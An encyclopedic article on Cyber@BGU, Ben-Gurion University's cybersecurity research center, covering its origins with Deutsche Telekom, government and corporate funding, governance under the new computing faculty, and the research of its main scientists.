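# Cyber@BGU: the cybersecurity research center at Ben-Gurion University

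## What is Cyber@BGU, and how did it begin?

Cyber@BGU (CBG) is the umbrella organization for cybersecurity research at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Beersheba, in southern Israel. It is based in the Advanced Technologies Park, a business park beside the campus, and Yuval Elovici, a professor of information systems engineering, directs it. It does applied research with companies and government agencies. According to the university's brochure *Securing the Connected World* (2019), Cyber@BGU had more than 160 researchers, students and technical staff. The university said its parts included the Telekom Innovation Laboratories (the Telekom lab), which the German telecommunications company Deutsche Telekom funds; the Cyber Security Research Center (CSRC), a joint venture with the Israeli government; and a Center for Computational Criminology, where researchers work with police investigators.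 Since 2025, Cyber@BGU has belonged to an institute in the university's new computing faculty.

The center's researchers build machine-learning models that detect attacks, and they study how attackers fool such models or use AI themselves. Three of them spoke about this at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2018. According to *BGU Cyber Security Experts Present in Davos* (2018), a release from Americans for Ben-Gurion University (the university's US donors' association), Elovici described attackers who use AI to hide their attacks, Bracha Shapira described defenders who use it to catch abnormal behavior, and Lior Rokach described attempts to get around the defenders' models. By January 2019, the Royal Bank of Canada had put $2 million into research at the center on defending AI-based systems against attack. In August 2025, Americans for Ben-Gurion University publicized *The Guardian*'s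 coverage of a report by Rokach and his colleague Michael Fire on the threats that AI chatbots pose.

The center began because a telephone company, Deutsche Telekom, wanted to keep malware, or malicious software, off its networks. Accounts differ on when it started. The university usually says 2004, when, by its account, Deutsche Telekom started paying for research in Beersheba. The first contract reported in the press dates from June 2005. Deutsche Telekom counts from 2006, when it and the university set up the Telekom lab. The CSRC, the part that the Israeli state helped to found, dates from 2014. Cyber@BGU has no founding date of its own, since the name came later and covered bodies that already existed.

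### From patients to networks

The university is the only source for the 2004 date. It gave that year in the 2019 brochure and in a report on a ceremony at the Telekom lab (Ben-Gurion University, 2013), but did not name a contract or a sum in either. The date is still plausible, because a large agreement in mid-2005 would normally follow some months of talks or trial work.

According to Hayadan, an Israeli science news site, Deutsche Telekom signed that $4 million agreement with B.G. Negev Technologies, the university's technology transfer company. The agreement covered the security of computers and communication networks. Elovici, who then headed the university's software engineering program, was to lead a group developing security products for Deutsche Telekom. B.G. Negev Technologies, now called BGN Technologies (BGN), still signs the university's research contracts with industry, including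 one with Boeing in January 2026 that Ynetnews valued at over $10 million in *Boeing and Ben-Gurion University launch aviation cybersecurity research center in Israel*.

According to Ben-Gurion University in 2006, the project combined Elovici's design for protecting data on networks with methods developed by Yuval Shahar, head of the university's Medical Informatics Research Center. Shahar had first created these methods for monitoring chronic patients and piecing together intelligence information. He wanted to turn the single measurements stored by hospital computers into the episodes that doctors think in. *Context-Sensitive Temporal Abstraction of Clinical Data* (Shahar, 1997) gives the example of daily hemoglobin readings, from which software should conclude that the patient has had "3 weeks of moderate anemia". This requires medical knowledge about what counts as moderate for each kind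 of patient and how long a gap between two readings the software may bridge. Shahar called this method knowledge-based temporal abstraction.

The Beersheba group applied it to computers. Antivirus programs of the time looked for a known worm's signature, a stretch of code that identifies it, and a worm could spread widely before its signature was ready. *Architecture for Identifying Electronic Threat Patterns*, a patent by Shahar, Shabtai and colleagues (2011), describes a system that monitors the computer's activity instead. The system collects raw measurements, such as processor use or the number of running programs, and records events, such as the opening of a browser. It then works out the context, because the same number of new network connections may be normal while somebody is using the computer and very high when nobody is. Within that context, it turns the numbers into labels (normal,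 high, rising, steady) and joins neighboring labels into the longest stretches of time it can. It then compares these stretches with patterns that a security expert has already entered.

One pattern in the patent covers malware that gets onto a computer while a person is browsing. The system infers an internet connection from the open browser. If the number of executable files and the number of files that run at startup both rise during that time, and no installation is under way, the system raises an alert. These facts are suspicious only in combination, and most of them occur every day on a healthy machine. The pattern for a worm also combines several events: a user runs an email attachment, a program opens the address book, and the computer repeatedly sends out the same content.

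Such a pattern describes how a whole class of malware behaves, so it can catch malware that nobody has seen before. In *Using the KBTA method for inferring computer and network security alerts*, Shabtai, Fledel and colleagues (2010) claimed to detect only new instances of *known* classes. Automatic monitoring cannot recognize a kind of attack for which no pattern exists. For those cases, the patent includes a visual tool that lets an analyst search the stored data and add new patterns. Once an analyst knows that a server was attacked, the system can also reexamine the preceding period, and an installation that looked harmless at the time may now look like the source.

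Deutsche Telekom owns the patent and paid for the 2010 paper. The first filing was in Israel on January 31, 2006, six days before the company signed a much larger agreement with the university.

### The Telekom lab

Kai-Uwe Ricke, then Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, came to Beersheba to sign the agreement on February 6, 2006. Deutsche Telekom committed $12.1 million over three years to a research institute at the university, which the university described as the company's first applied research institute outside Germany. The other signatories were Rivka Carmi, the acting university president; Moti Herskowitz, its vice-president for research; Netta Cohen, the head of BGN; and Elovici, as director of the new institute. Deutsche Telekom later confirmed the year and the sum, and described the institute as an academic satellite of its laboratories at the Technical University in Berlin.

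The Telekom lab started as a general telecommunications laboratory with a strong focus on security, one of its first three research areas. The security research aimed to move protection from the handset into the network, so that customers would get a personal security zone without installing anything. In the second area, researchers were to combine software components from different networks and fit them to a customer's business processes. The third area was ease of use, including how people talk to machines. The lab kept some of this breadth, and in 2013 it was also working on recommender systems, which predict what a customer will like, and on analyzing large data sets in real time.

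Accounts of the funding differ slightly. Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Deutsche Telekom Doubling R&D Investment in Israel* (2009), which relied on an interview in the business paper *TheMarker*, put the total for the first three years at $16 million. That figure most likely combines the $4 million agreement of 2005 with the $12.1 million of 2006. René Obermann, who had succeeded Ricke, told *TheMarker* that he meant to double the company's research spending in Israel over the next three years, with the lab as one of several recipients. The company wanted 150 people in Beersheba, compared with 200 at its research center in Germany.

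The lab seems to have received less than that. Deutsche Telekom put its investment from 2006 to 2014 at nearly €35 million, an average of a little under €4 million a year, or roughly $5 million at the exchange rates of the time. The 2006 agreement had already provided $4 million a year, so whatever Deutsche Telekom doubled in Israel was probably not this lab's budget. Still, nine years of steady funding is unusual in sponsored research. When Obermann and his successor, Timotheus Höttges, opened the lab's larger premises in the Advanced Technologies Park on November 26, 2013, the university counted about 100 researchers, graduate students and programmers there. Deutsche Telekom counted about 50 colleagues not long afterwards, perhaps because it left out the students.

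In *Israel*, an article on its business there, Deutsche Telekom credited the research with specific improvements to its products. It named honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers so that defenders can detect and study them. At the 2013 ceremony, Elovici said that Ben-Gurion University had become Israel's leading academic institution in cybersecurity, thanks in no small part to Deutsche Telekom's investment. He was speaking in front of two of the sponsor's chief executives, which makes the claim less reliable. He also said, more believably, that the affiliation helped to attract good graduate students who wanted to work on the company's projects.

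### The state joins in

The park the lab moved into was a partnership between the university, the city of Beersheba and two developers, KUD and Gav-Yam. Deutsche Telekom and the university were among the tenants of its first building. The Israeli government had larger plans for the site, and in July 2013 the Cabinet told the Israel National Cyber Bureau, a young body in the Prime Minister's Office, to plan a cyber center in Beersheba that would combine industry, research and education. The decision was part of the civilian response to the army's move to the Negev, the Prime Minister's Office explained in *PM Netanyahu dedicates Be'er Sheva high-tech park* (2013). The government set aside 40 million shekels over three years for companies that opened cyber innovation centers in the city.

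On January 27, 2014, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced CyberSpark, the government's scheme for filling the land and buildings of the Advanced Technologies Park with cybersecurity companies, academic researchers, security bodies and national agencies. The government hoped that they would share staff and equipment. *PM Netanyahu opens Cybertech 2014* (2014), from the Israeli Prime Minister's Office, lists Deutsche Telekom among the companies already active in the scheme, so the government could build on the existing laboratory in Beersheba.

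A tax break followed in July 2014, letting cybersecurity employers in the park keep part of the income tax they withheld from their workers' pay. According to the Israeli Prime Minister's Office's *Cabinet approves tax break for National Cyber Park* (2014), the goal was 3,000 jobs within a decade, half the number of people then working in cybersecurity in Israel. Five years later, the university counted some 3,000 high-tech employees at more than 70 companies in the park. This count does not show whether the goal was met early, because it includes firms such as the website builder Wix and the advertising company Taboola and does not specify how many of the jobs were in cybersecurity.

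In the same months, IBM and the university set up a center of excellence for protecting critical infrastructure. They announced the plan in late January 2014, as reported by Ben-Gurion University (2014), and launched the center on May 18, according to a later report by Ben-Gurion University (2014). The Telekom lab was eight years old by then, although the university's 2019 brochure lists the IBM center first and says the university's expertise drew IBM to create it "early on." IBM may have worked with the university before, but neither 2014 report mentions it. Yaron Wolfsthal, an IBM manager, was to lead the center, which was on campus. An IBM executive expected it to need more than 50 people and several million dollars, according to Globes' *IBM setting up Beersheva cyber center*.

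In April 2014, the university and the National Cyber Bureau made the agreement that mattered most for Cyber@BGU, worth $8.5 million over three years. Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *BGU and Israel's Cyber Bureau's $8.5M Agreement* (2014) presented this as money for CyberSpark as a whole, including a research center. iHLS's *Knights of the South* reported 30 million shekels over the same three years, about the same sum, but described it as an investment in the research center alone. The second version is more convincing because the government was already using a separate budget to pay companies to come to Beersheba. The research center was the CSRC, headed by Elovici.

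Dan Blumberg, a senior research official at the university, said that the agreement would fund long-term theoretical research. By contrast, the university said in 2013 that the Telekom lab's mission was to investigate technologies that "provide a competitive advantage" for Deutsche Telekom. In such an arrangement, as with the malware patent, university researchers solve a sponsor's problem and the sponsor owns the solution. Companies seldom pay for theoretical research because it may have no customer and may take longer than any product plan allows, which is the usual argument for government funding.

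It is unclear how theoretical the CSRC was. Ben-Gurion University's *Securing the Connected World* (2015), an earlier booklet with the same title as the 2019 brochure, promised that CSRC members could do basic research. But it also gave the CSRC the task of developing solutions to protect critical national infrastructure, and announced that its future building would hold laboratories for malware, mobile security and confidential research. Those subjects are practical, and secrecy conflicts with the open publication that academics expect of basic research. Elovici also ran both the CSRC and the Telekom lab, and by 2018 Shapira and Rokach belonged to both.

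### One name for several bodies

*Welcome To The Blog of The Cyber Security Labs*, the undated first post on the center's blog, uses an older name for the center, Ben-Gurion University's Cyber Security Labs. It describes the labs as three months old but staffed by people with decades of experience.

The name Cyber@BGU was in print by February 2015, on the cover of that year's booklet. It seems to have been a heading for all the university's work in the field. In the booklet, the university described the Telekom lab and the CSRC one after the other and mentioned no organization above them. It also wrote that the Telekom lab had opened "more than a decade ago", which fits the first collaboration in 2004 but is wrong for a lab that dates from 2006. Such errors probably explain some of the confusion over founding dates.

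By January 2018, the name referred to an actual organization. In the release on the Davos meeting, the donors' association described Cyber@BGU as a shared research platform that included the CSRC and the Telekom lab. The police center joined them later that year. On its staff page, Cyber@BGU has since described itself as responsible for all of the university's cybersecurity research and industrial collaborations. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2019 brochure, in which the university also credited cybersecurity work to its departments of computer science, electrical engineering, education and emergency medicine.

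## How is the center run, and who pays for it?

Cyber@BGU adds management and laboratory space to the university's ordinary structure. Its professors hold their academic posts elsewhere in the university, and the center connects them with sponsors. BGN signs the contracts, and graduate students and programmers do much of the work.

### The umbrella and the bodies under it

The January 2019 brochure is still the fullest published account of the center's structure. In it, Ben-Gurion University mentioned three main bodies (the CSRC, the Telekom lab and the Center for Computational Criminology) and dozens of research collaborations with companies.

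In 2019 the CSRC had three laboratories, for malware, the Internet of Things (everyday objects with a network connection) and advanced cybersecurity. A laboratory can be largely one researcher's group. Nir Nissim headed the Malware Lab, which had 17 research students in early 2018, according to Cyber@BGU's *Press*.

In practice the layers overlap. Nissim's post was in industrial engineering, while most of his colleagues at the center belonged to the Department of Software and Information Systems Engineering. The software company Amdocs opened a joint AI laboratory at the university with that department. Bracha Shapira led the laboratory, but the CSRC's head of research and development helped to open it. It is hard to tell from outside whether such a laboratory belongs to the department or the center.

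The police joined on February 28, 2018, when Commissioner Roni Alsheikh and Rivka Carmi, then the university's president, signed the agreement for the criminology center. Shalev (2018) reported in *Israeli University Launches Lab to Fight Crime Using AI and Big Data* that the center's researchers would help investigators search social media for evidence and identify anonymous cybercriminals. They would work alongside officers of the police cyber unit and build computer models that track patterns in cybercrime. Lior Rokach, the center's head, expected the analysis of large data sets to "predict and prevent crime" and to matter more to policing than DNA testing had. The announcement did not include a budget.

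The university and Cyber@BGU have both described the center since 2019, but neither has updated the brochure's count of more than 160 people. In Cyber@BGU's *Professional Activities*, an undated list of his posts, Elovici wrote that the Telekom lab had about 10 faculty members and some 80 graduate students and programmers. So perhaps one person in nine was a professor, and most of the others would leave when they finished a degree or a project. Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Cyber Security*, also undated, gives some 100 researchers and students for the Telekom lab and the CSRC together. That is only slightly more than Elovici's figure for the Telekom lab alone, probably because many people belonged to both.

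### The new faculty

In the summer of 2025, Ben-Gurion University merged its departments of computer science and of software and information systems engineering into the Stein Faculty of Computer and Information Science. The Schulich Foundation, a Canadian charity, made a large gift toward the new faculty in honor of the investor David Stein. The university expected the faculty to have about 80 academic staff, half of them AI researchers, and roughly 2,200 undergraduates, 400 master's students and 170 doctoral students. The computer scientist Matya Katz became dean for a three-year term.

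The merger abolished the department where most of Cyber@BGU's professors worked. In April 2025, the center's *Meet the team* listed Elovici and seven other researchers, and he and six of the others were in software and information systems engineering. The new faculty has no departments. It separates teaching from research and divides the research among five institutes: theory of computing, interdisciplinary computational science, foundations of AI, applied AI, and S³, the Institute for Software, Systems and Security. According to Ben-Gurion University's *About the Faculty*, each researcher chooses an institute and may later switch.

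Cyber@BGU is now formally part of the S³ institute, which also covers databases, software engineering and high-performance computing. Danny Hendler, not Elovici, chairs the institute. Hendler works on distributed computing, the study of how many processors or machines cooperate on a task, and was once a vice president at the software company AppStream.

It is unclear how much authority goes with that chair. Ben-Gurion University's *Institute for Software, Systems and Security (S³)* describes the center as a research hub where graduate students can work under affiliated professors. It does not specify who approves the center's budget, who appoints its director or whether Elovici answers to Hendler. Professors are free to choose their institute, so one who studies attacks on AI might prefer the applied AI institute. The university has not explained whether that person would still belong to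 Cyber@BGU. Daily work has probably changed little, since the center keeps its own name, premises and sponsors.

### Elovici and his managers

Elovici has directed the Telekom lab since it opened and the CSRC since 2014, and he heads Cyber@BGU as a whole. The same person has therefore dealt with the largest known company sponsor, the state and the professors for more than a decade. He earned his first two degrees, in computer and electrical engineering, at Ben-Gurion University and a doctorate in information systems at Tel Aviv University.

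Outside the university, he lists membership of two national committees that advise the Israeli government, one on cybersecurity research and one on protecting critical infrastructure. He headed the scientific committee of Cabarnit, a consortium of seven security companies and ten academic groups that the Israeli trade ministry financed with around $7 million a year. He has also been research director of iTrust, a cybersecurity research center at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The Beersheba staff page still listed the iTrust post in April 2025, but Cybertech's *Prof. Yuval Elovoci*, a conference biography online in March 2026, does not mention it, so he may have given it up.

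Elovici has also turned research into companies, sometimes with his own staff and students. In February 2014, the start-up Titanium Core beat 34 other cybersecurity companies in a competition and won a $1 million investment. Elovici had founded it with Dudu Mimran, then the Telekom lab's chief technology officer, and Mordechai Guri, a doctoral student, according to The Algemeiner's *Ben-Gurion University Start-Up Wins $1 Million ‘Cybertition’* (2014). Elovici and Mimran also co-founded Morphisec that year. Morphisec sells "moving target defense", which keeps changing parts of a computer system so that attackers cannot rely on what they have learned about it. Ben-Gurion University's *Success Stories and Startups* presents the company as built on the university's technology.

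Three managers have run the center with him:

- Dudu Mimran has been the Telekom lab's chief technology officer since 2005, according to The Org's *Dudu Mimran*. He shaped its technology strategy, looked for new business and recruited staff.
- Oleg Brodt, a former technology lawyer, directed research and development at both the Telekom lab and Cyber@BGU. In the 2019 brochure, he was the center's contact for companies that wanted to work with it.
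- Yehudith Naftalovich directs operations, staffing and finance. She plans the budgets, sets up and maintains the contracts, and handles relations with companies and the university.

All three were on the staff page in April 2025, but Brodt has since moved. Cybertech's *Oleg Brodt* lists him as AI lead in the technology office of the National Cyber Directorate, the successor to the government body that co-founded the CSRC. He is still a doctoral candidate at the university. Mimran and Naftalovich may still be in their posts, but the staff page is the latest evidence for both. Elovici was still head of the CSRC in January 2026, when the university announced its agreement with Boeing.

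### One contract: Boeing

Boeing funds work at the center through a framework agreement worth over $10 million over five years. The university and Boeing announced it on January 27, 2026, according to Egozi in *Boeing and Ben-Gurion University Launch USD 10 Million Cybersecurity Center*. BGN arranged the deal and signed it for the university. A framework agreement normally sets the overall terms and leaves individual projects for later. This one creates a Boeing–BGU research center inside Cyber@BGU's premises, where professors and graduate students will work with Boeing's experts on protecting aircraft and space systems, including autonomous ones.

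That comes to about $2 million a year, half of what Deutsche Telekom promised in 2006, not adjusted for inflation. It is still a large sum for university research, and it covers a longer period than the first Telekom lab contract, which ran for three years.

Ynetnews's report on the announcement quoted three university officials: the president, Daniel Chamovitz; Dan Blumberg, now vice president for regional and industrial development; and Elovici. It did not quote Hendler or the dean of the new faculty, although the faculty was already half a year old. This fits the view that contracts with industry still go through BGN, Blumberg's office and Elovici, with little involvement from the S³ institute, but it is weak evidence because press releases usually quote the most senior people available.

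The partners named only broad subjects, such as secure communications and resilient autonomous platforms. They did not say who will own the inventions, whether Boeing may delay the publication of a paper, or to what extent the work will serve military aircraft. Ido Nehushtan, the president of Boeing Israel, pointed out on that occasion that Boeing supplies the Israeli army with fighter jets, helicopter gunships and missiles.

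### Does Deutsche Telekom still pay?

Deutsche Telekom was still working with the Beersheba lab in 2025 and probably still funds it, but the last funding total it gave covers 2006 to 2014. At MWC Barcelona 2025, a mobile industry fair, the lab exhibited a joint project for voice calls over satellite links. The system converts speech to text and back, which cuts the bandwidth of a call by a factor of 100, according to the fair's entry, *Vox Machina*. The entry describes the lab as a joint hub of the company and the university, located "at CBG".

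There is less evidence for 2026. T-Labs (2025), the front page of Deutsche Telekom's research department, listed Elovici among its team and Ben-Gurion University among its main university partners, and the company was still adding news to that page in May 2026. In June 2026, the university's research database still listed the lab, with Elovici as its director. Ben-Gurion University's *Deutsche Telekom Innovation Laboratories* credits the lab with a 2025 paper on attacks against machine learning in Open RAN, a design that lets phone companies combine radio equipment from different makers. The topic clearly matters to phone companies, but the funding for a paper published in 2025 may date from several years earlier.

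By November 2026, Deutsche Telekom had replaced the front page with a shorter one that does not mention Beersheba. It names no partner universities at all, so the omission does not show that the partnership has ended. According to the new page, T-Labs has just over 40 researchers, scientists and corporate experts. The Beersheba lab alone once had twice as many people, so either the count excludes it or the lab is now much smaller. A current contract would settle whether the partnership continues, but neither side has published one.

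### What sponsors could influence

Other money comes from companies and state bodies. The Royal Bank of Canada, PayPal, Lenovo and Fujitsu have all worked with the university on cybersecurity or AI. Rafael, an Israeli arms maker, signed a multi-year research agreement with BGN in 2019, and the first projects were on sensors for self-driving vehicles, according to Israel Defense's *Rafael Signs Strategic Research Collaboration with Ben-Gurion University* (2019). On the center's staff page, Asaf Shabtai and Rami Puzis both list the Israeli Ministry of Defense among the funders of projects they have led. The brochure and the center's website name many sponsors but few sums, so it is impossible to work out each one's share of the budget.

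Sponsors' influence on the choice of subjects is clearest at the Telekom lab, whose members do applied research based on "strategic plans outlined by Deutsche Telekom", as Elovici describes it. A company would expect this for its money, and the professors can still propose ideas within those plans. But questions that nobody funds, such as how a phone company should limit its own use of customers' data, probably get less attention. A professor who loses one sponsor can turn to another, but nearly all the sponsors buy or sell security technology, or use it in policing and defense, and they tend to want similar things.

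Publication seems to have suffered less. Elovici reported about 60 papers and 12 patent applications a year from the Telekom lab. A sponsor that wanted secrecy would not allow five papers for every patent application. A company usually needs to file for a patent before the inventors publish, so the most common effect is probably a delay. However, these totals don't show which results were withheld, and they cover only Deutsche Telekom.

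Secrecy is more likely in work for the police and the defense ministry. Detectives have good reasons to hide how they unmask a suspect. But outsiders need to know how often software meant to predict crime is wrong and whom it wrongly flags, and they can check that only if the police let the researchers publish. The criminology center's founders did not say how they would handle this.

The staff's own businesses create another possible conflict of interest. In early 2018, Nissim's Malware Lab warned that attackers could take over hospital scanners and harm patients. Elovici supervised the study, part of a larger project called Cyber-Med. He also co-founded CyberMed, a company that secures medical imaging devices. Universities encourage professors to commercialize their work, and the warning may have been right. But a hospital manager reading it would still want to know that one of the researchers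 had an interest in selling the remedy, whether he founded the company before or after the study.

Published criticism has targeted the university as a whole. The BDS movement, which campaigns for boycotts of Israel, objects to the university's Homeland Security Institute, whose partners include arms companies and the defense ministry, and to the army's technology campus next door. The movement's *Israeli Universities Attacking Campus Uprising Uphold Israel's Crimes Against Palestinians* argues that the campus is meant to bring the army and the university closer together. The university advertised similar ties in its 2019 brochure for Cyber@BGU, which promised that army technology units moving to the site would have access to the university's research and teaching facilities.

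Some academics have acted on such objections. The University of Florence's department of mathematics and computer science ended its relationship with Ben-Gurion University, according to Ynet's *University of Florence cuts ties with Israeli institutions*. The department's field is close to the center's, but there is no sign that Cyber@BGU lost a project or partner.

In its reply to the boycott calls, Ben-Gurion University (2025) stated that it "operates autonomously in all academic matters" and that it is wrong to portray Israeli universities as governmental or military institutions. This is a fair description of who governs the university, but it does not answer the narrower objection to the work the university agrees to do. Cyber@BGU chose its contracts with the police and Boeing, and the government co-founded the CSRC.

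## Who are the main researchers, and what do their groups do?

Besides Elovici, the center's April 2025 staff page lists Asaf Shabtai, Yisroel Mirsky, Lior Rokach, Rami Puzis, Bracha Shapira, Nir Nissim and Yossi Oren. It does not list Michael Fire, who co-wrote the 2025 AI chatbot report with Rokach.

The page shows whom the center counted as members, but some of the biographies are years old. Cyber@BGU gives Shabtai the title of professor but also describes him as a senior lecturer, which is equivalent to an assistant professor. By August 2026, Ben-Gurion University's research portal listed him as a full professor and laboratory director. Puzis and Oren are also listed on the page as senior lecturers, but both are now associate professors, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Prof. Rami Puzis* and Oren Lab's *Yossi Oren*. Shapira's biography describes her as deputy dean of engineering,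 but she now heads the new faculty's Institute for Applied AI Research, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Prof. Bracha Shapira*.

The list also no longer matches the university's formal structure. Elovici, Shabtai, Puzis and Oren are in the S³ institute, to which the center belongs, but at least three of the eight researchers are not. Rokach is in Shapira's institute, as Ben-Gurion University's *Lior Rokach* shows, and Nissim is in industrial engineering, outside the computing faculty. The center probably still includes researchers from outside S³, since Nissim's laboratory was on its website in May 2026. Rokach and Shapira may well have stayed too, but the latest evidence that they belong is the April 2025 page.

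### Which laboratories does the center have?

In 2019 the CSRC had laboratories for malware, the Internet of Things (IoT) and advanced cybersecurity. In May 2026, Cyber@BGU's *Labs* page listed Nissim's Malware Lab, Shabtai's IoT Security Research Lab and Mirsky's Offensive AI Lab. The malware and IoT laboratories had therefore lasted at least seven years, while the Offensive AI Lab, which studies attackers' use of AI, appeared in place of the advanced cybersecurity laboratory. Mirsky more likely built a new group than took over that laboratory, because he had only recently finished his doctorate when the 2019 brochure came out.

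Both lists omit much of the security research around the center. Oren runs his own laboratory, which is on neither list. In the 2019 brochure, Ben-Gurion University placed an Implementation Security Lab in the software and information systems department, and implementation security is Oren's subject. Rokach's machine learning laboratory is also missing from both lists, although Deutsche Telekom has funded his research. The lists therefore show what the center chose to put under its own name better than they show what its members study.

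### Asaf Shabtai and the Internet of Things

Shabtai earned all his degrees at Ben-Gurion University, from two bachelor's degrees in 1998 to a doctorate in 2011. He has led projects for Deutsche Telekom since 2005. He worked on the group's early malware patent and the related 2010 paper.

His laboratory studies connected objects such as cameras and thermostats. Its researchers identify the devices on a network, detect attacks from hijacked ones, and look for weaknesses in the devices. Owners usually cannot install antivirus software on a camera, but because the camera has to use the network, someone else can monitor its traffic.

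Software can usually identify a device from the size and timing of its packets, the servers it contacts and how often it contacts them, without reading the data it sends, which may be encrypted. A video camera, for instance, may send a long, heavy stream, while a light bulb exchanges a few small messages. Researchers record traffic from devices they know, train a model to tell the types apart, and run it on traffic from unknown devices. A company can compare the result with a whitelist, a list of permitted device types, and block anything else.

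A home router makes it harder to identify devices because network address translation (NAT) gives them all one shared public address. Software inside the home can examine each device's traffic separately, but the internet provider receives a single mixed stream. According to Cyber@BGU, the laboratory works on identification on both sides of the router. Identification from the provider's side is harder but more useful to a phone company, which could warn customers about an infected camera without installing anything in their homes. The company would also learn which devices its customers own, and some customers would not welcome that.

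In the 2018 paper *N-BaIoT*, Shabtai, Mirsky, Elovici and others used autoencoders to detect whether a device has been hijacked, which its type alone does not reveal. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. If researchers train it only on a device's normal traffic, it reconstructs that kind of traffic well and other kinds badly. If an attacker adds a camera to a botnet, a group of hijacked devices that attack on command, the camera starts contacting strangers' computers. The reconstruction error then jumps, and the system raises an alert.

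Unlike the system in the group's early patent, an autoencoder needs no patterns from an expert, so it can catch kinds of attack that nobody has described. Connected devices suit the method because most of them do only a few things. But a software update can change a healthy device's traffic and cause a false alarm, and if a device was infected during training, the model will treat the infection as normal.

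Shabtai also studies how much energy security software uses. *Green Security*, a 2024 paper, presents a way to measure and reduce that energy use. He wrote the paper with Elovici and two of the center's managers, Brodt and Mimran, among others.

### Yisroel Mirsky and the Offensive AI Lab

Elovici and Shapira supervised Mirsky's 2018 doctorate, which Ben-Gurion University lists as *Online Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Securing the Internet of Things*. "Online" means that the software checks data as it arrives, which is useful on small devices that cannot store much of it. Mirsky then spent two years in Wenke Lee's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, working on malware and on finding software vulnerabilities.

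He came back to Beersheba as a lecturer and set up the Offensive AI Research Lab, which studies how attackers use AI and tries to find countermeasures before an attack becomes common. One of its main subjects is the real-time deepfake, an imitation of a person's voice or face that works during a live call. A scammer could use one to imitate someone's voice and get money from their elderly parent, according to the website of Zuckerman Scholars, a fellowship program that supports him.

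Mirsky planned to spend part of the fellowship on master's and doctoral students, whom he hoped to recruit before Israel's technology companies did. Those companies compete with the center for workers, and some also fund its research.

Some of his earlier work had little to do with AI. In 2017, he, Mordechai Guri and Elovici studied distributed denial-of-service attacks on the American 911 emergency number, in which many hijacked devices call at once so that genuine callers cannot get through. In the 2015 paper *BitWhisper*, he, Guri and others used heat to send signals between two air-gapped computers, which are kept off outside networks for security.

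### Lior Rokach and machine learning

Rokach came to security from data analysis and business. He served in Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, and worked in information technology for more than 15 years. In 2000, he co-founded Kamoon, which raised $25 million and made software that directed employees' questions to the right expert in their company. He finished his doctorate at Tel Aviv University in 2004 and joined Ben-Gurion University the next year. According to his own page, the machine learning laboratory he started in March 2006 has taken part in more than fifty projects. His funders have included Deutsche Telekom, General Motors, the US defense research agency DARPA and the Israeli Ministry of Defense.

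Rokach specializes in ensemble learning, which combines the predictions of several models. This helps if the models make different mistakes. In malware detection, for example, one model might examine a file's code and another the program's behavior, so the second may detect a virus that the first misses. Rokach says he has developed algorithms that identify malware, and he helped bring machine learning to the Beersheba group.

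One of his patents covers verifying a computer user's identity by typing rhythm, which, unlike a password, can reveal after login that someone else has taken over the keyboard. Another covers a method for estimating how much damage a leak of particular data could do, which would help a company decide what to guard most closely.

On February 12, 2026, the United Nations General Assembly appointed Rokach to the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for a term ending February 11, 2029. Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly approved the whole list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the United States considered the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The UN's account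 of the meeting records no objection to Rokach.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to publish an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. The United Nations' *FAQ* explains that the panel summarizes existing research for governments and cannot set or enforce rules. The panel published its first assessment on July 1, 2026. The main warning in its *Preliminary Report* was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The next report is due in time for a meeting of governments in May 2027.

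Rokach is the only Israeli on the panel. Ben-Gurion University called him Israel's "sole representative" in its announcement, but members serve in a personal capacity, and he has said that he does not represent the state. But the Israeli government wanted an Israeli to apply. In JNS's *Important for Israeli to be on United Nations panel on artificial intelligence*, Rokach said that the Foreign Ministry had told him about the call for experts and stressed why he should answer it.

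He told JNS that he would emphasize AI safety, by which he meant making sure that AI works as designed and building controls against unintended harm. He also worried that people can easily get around the safeguards in chatbots. His security experience is useful for this work, but he also has a commercial interest in the field as a co-founder of four AI companies. The panel requires its members to disclose such interests.

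The seat brings the center some prestige at most. Rokach holds it as an individual, and the university's president credited the Stein Faculty, not Cyber@BGU.

### Is Michael Fire part of the center?

Michael Fire is a senior lecturer in the Stein Faculty and founded the Fire AI Lab. He researches safe AI, data science, and security and privacy. He is probably not a member of Cyber@BGU, at least formally. His Ben-Gurion University profile, *Michael Fire*, lists him under the Institute for Interdisciplinary Computational Science, not S³, and gives him no role at the center.

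Michael Fire's earlier career was closer to the center's work. After a master's degree in mathematics at Bar-Ilan University, he earned his doctorate in the department where most of the center's professors worked. Ben-Gurion University's *Dr. Michael Fire* lists his doctoral subject as data security and social networks, which Elovici also studied. Fire then did postdoctoral research in data science at the University of Washington before returning to Beersheba, where he founded the Data Science for Social Good Lab. The Fire AI Lab may be the same group under a new name.

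Fire's shared department, related subject and joint report with Rokach show that he works with people at the center, but they do not make him a member. The staff page doesn't list him, which is some evidence that he isn't one, although its biographies are so old that it could also have missed a newcomer. It is safest to describe him as a colleague in the same faculty. The chatbot report therefore counts as the center's work only through Rokach, who is now in a different institute from the one that contains the center.

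### Nissim, Puzis, Shapira and Oren

Nissim finished his doctorate at the university in 2016 with a scholarship from the state's cyber bureau, which also supported his Malware Lab. He developed methods of active learning, in which software chooses the next files for a human expert to examine. New files appear much faster than experts can check them, so their time is best spent on the files that will improve the detector most. By April 2019, he had taken up a fellowship at Stanford University to work on medical device security, according to Americans for BGU's *BGU’s Cyber Warrior* (2019).

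A later system, *Bon-APT*, listed in dblp's *Nir Nissim*, deals with malware from advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced groups that stay inside a victim's network for a long time. Nissim and Gil Shenderovitz (2024) divided a program's requests to the operating system into time periods and used these to detect the malware, attribute it to a group and explain the result.

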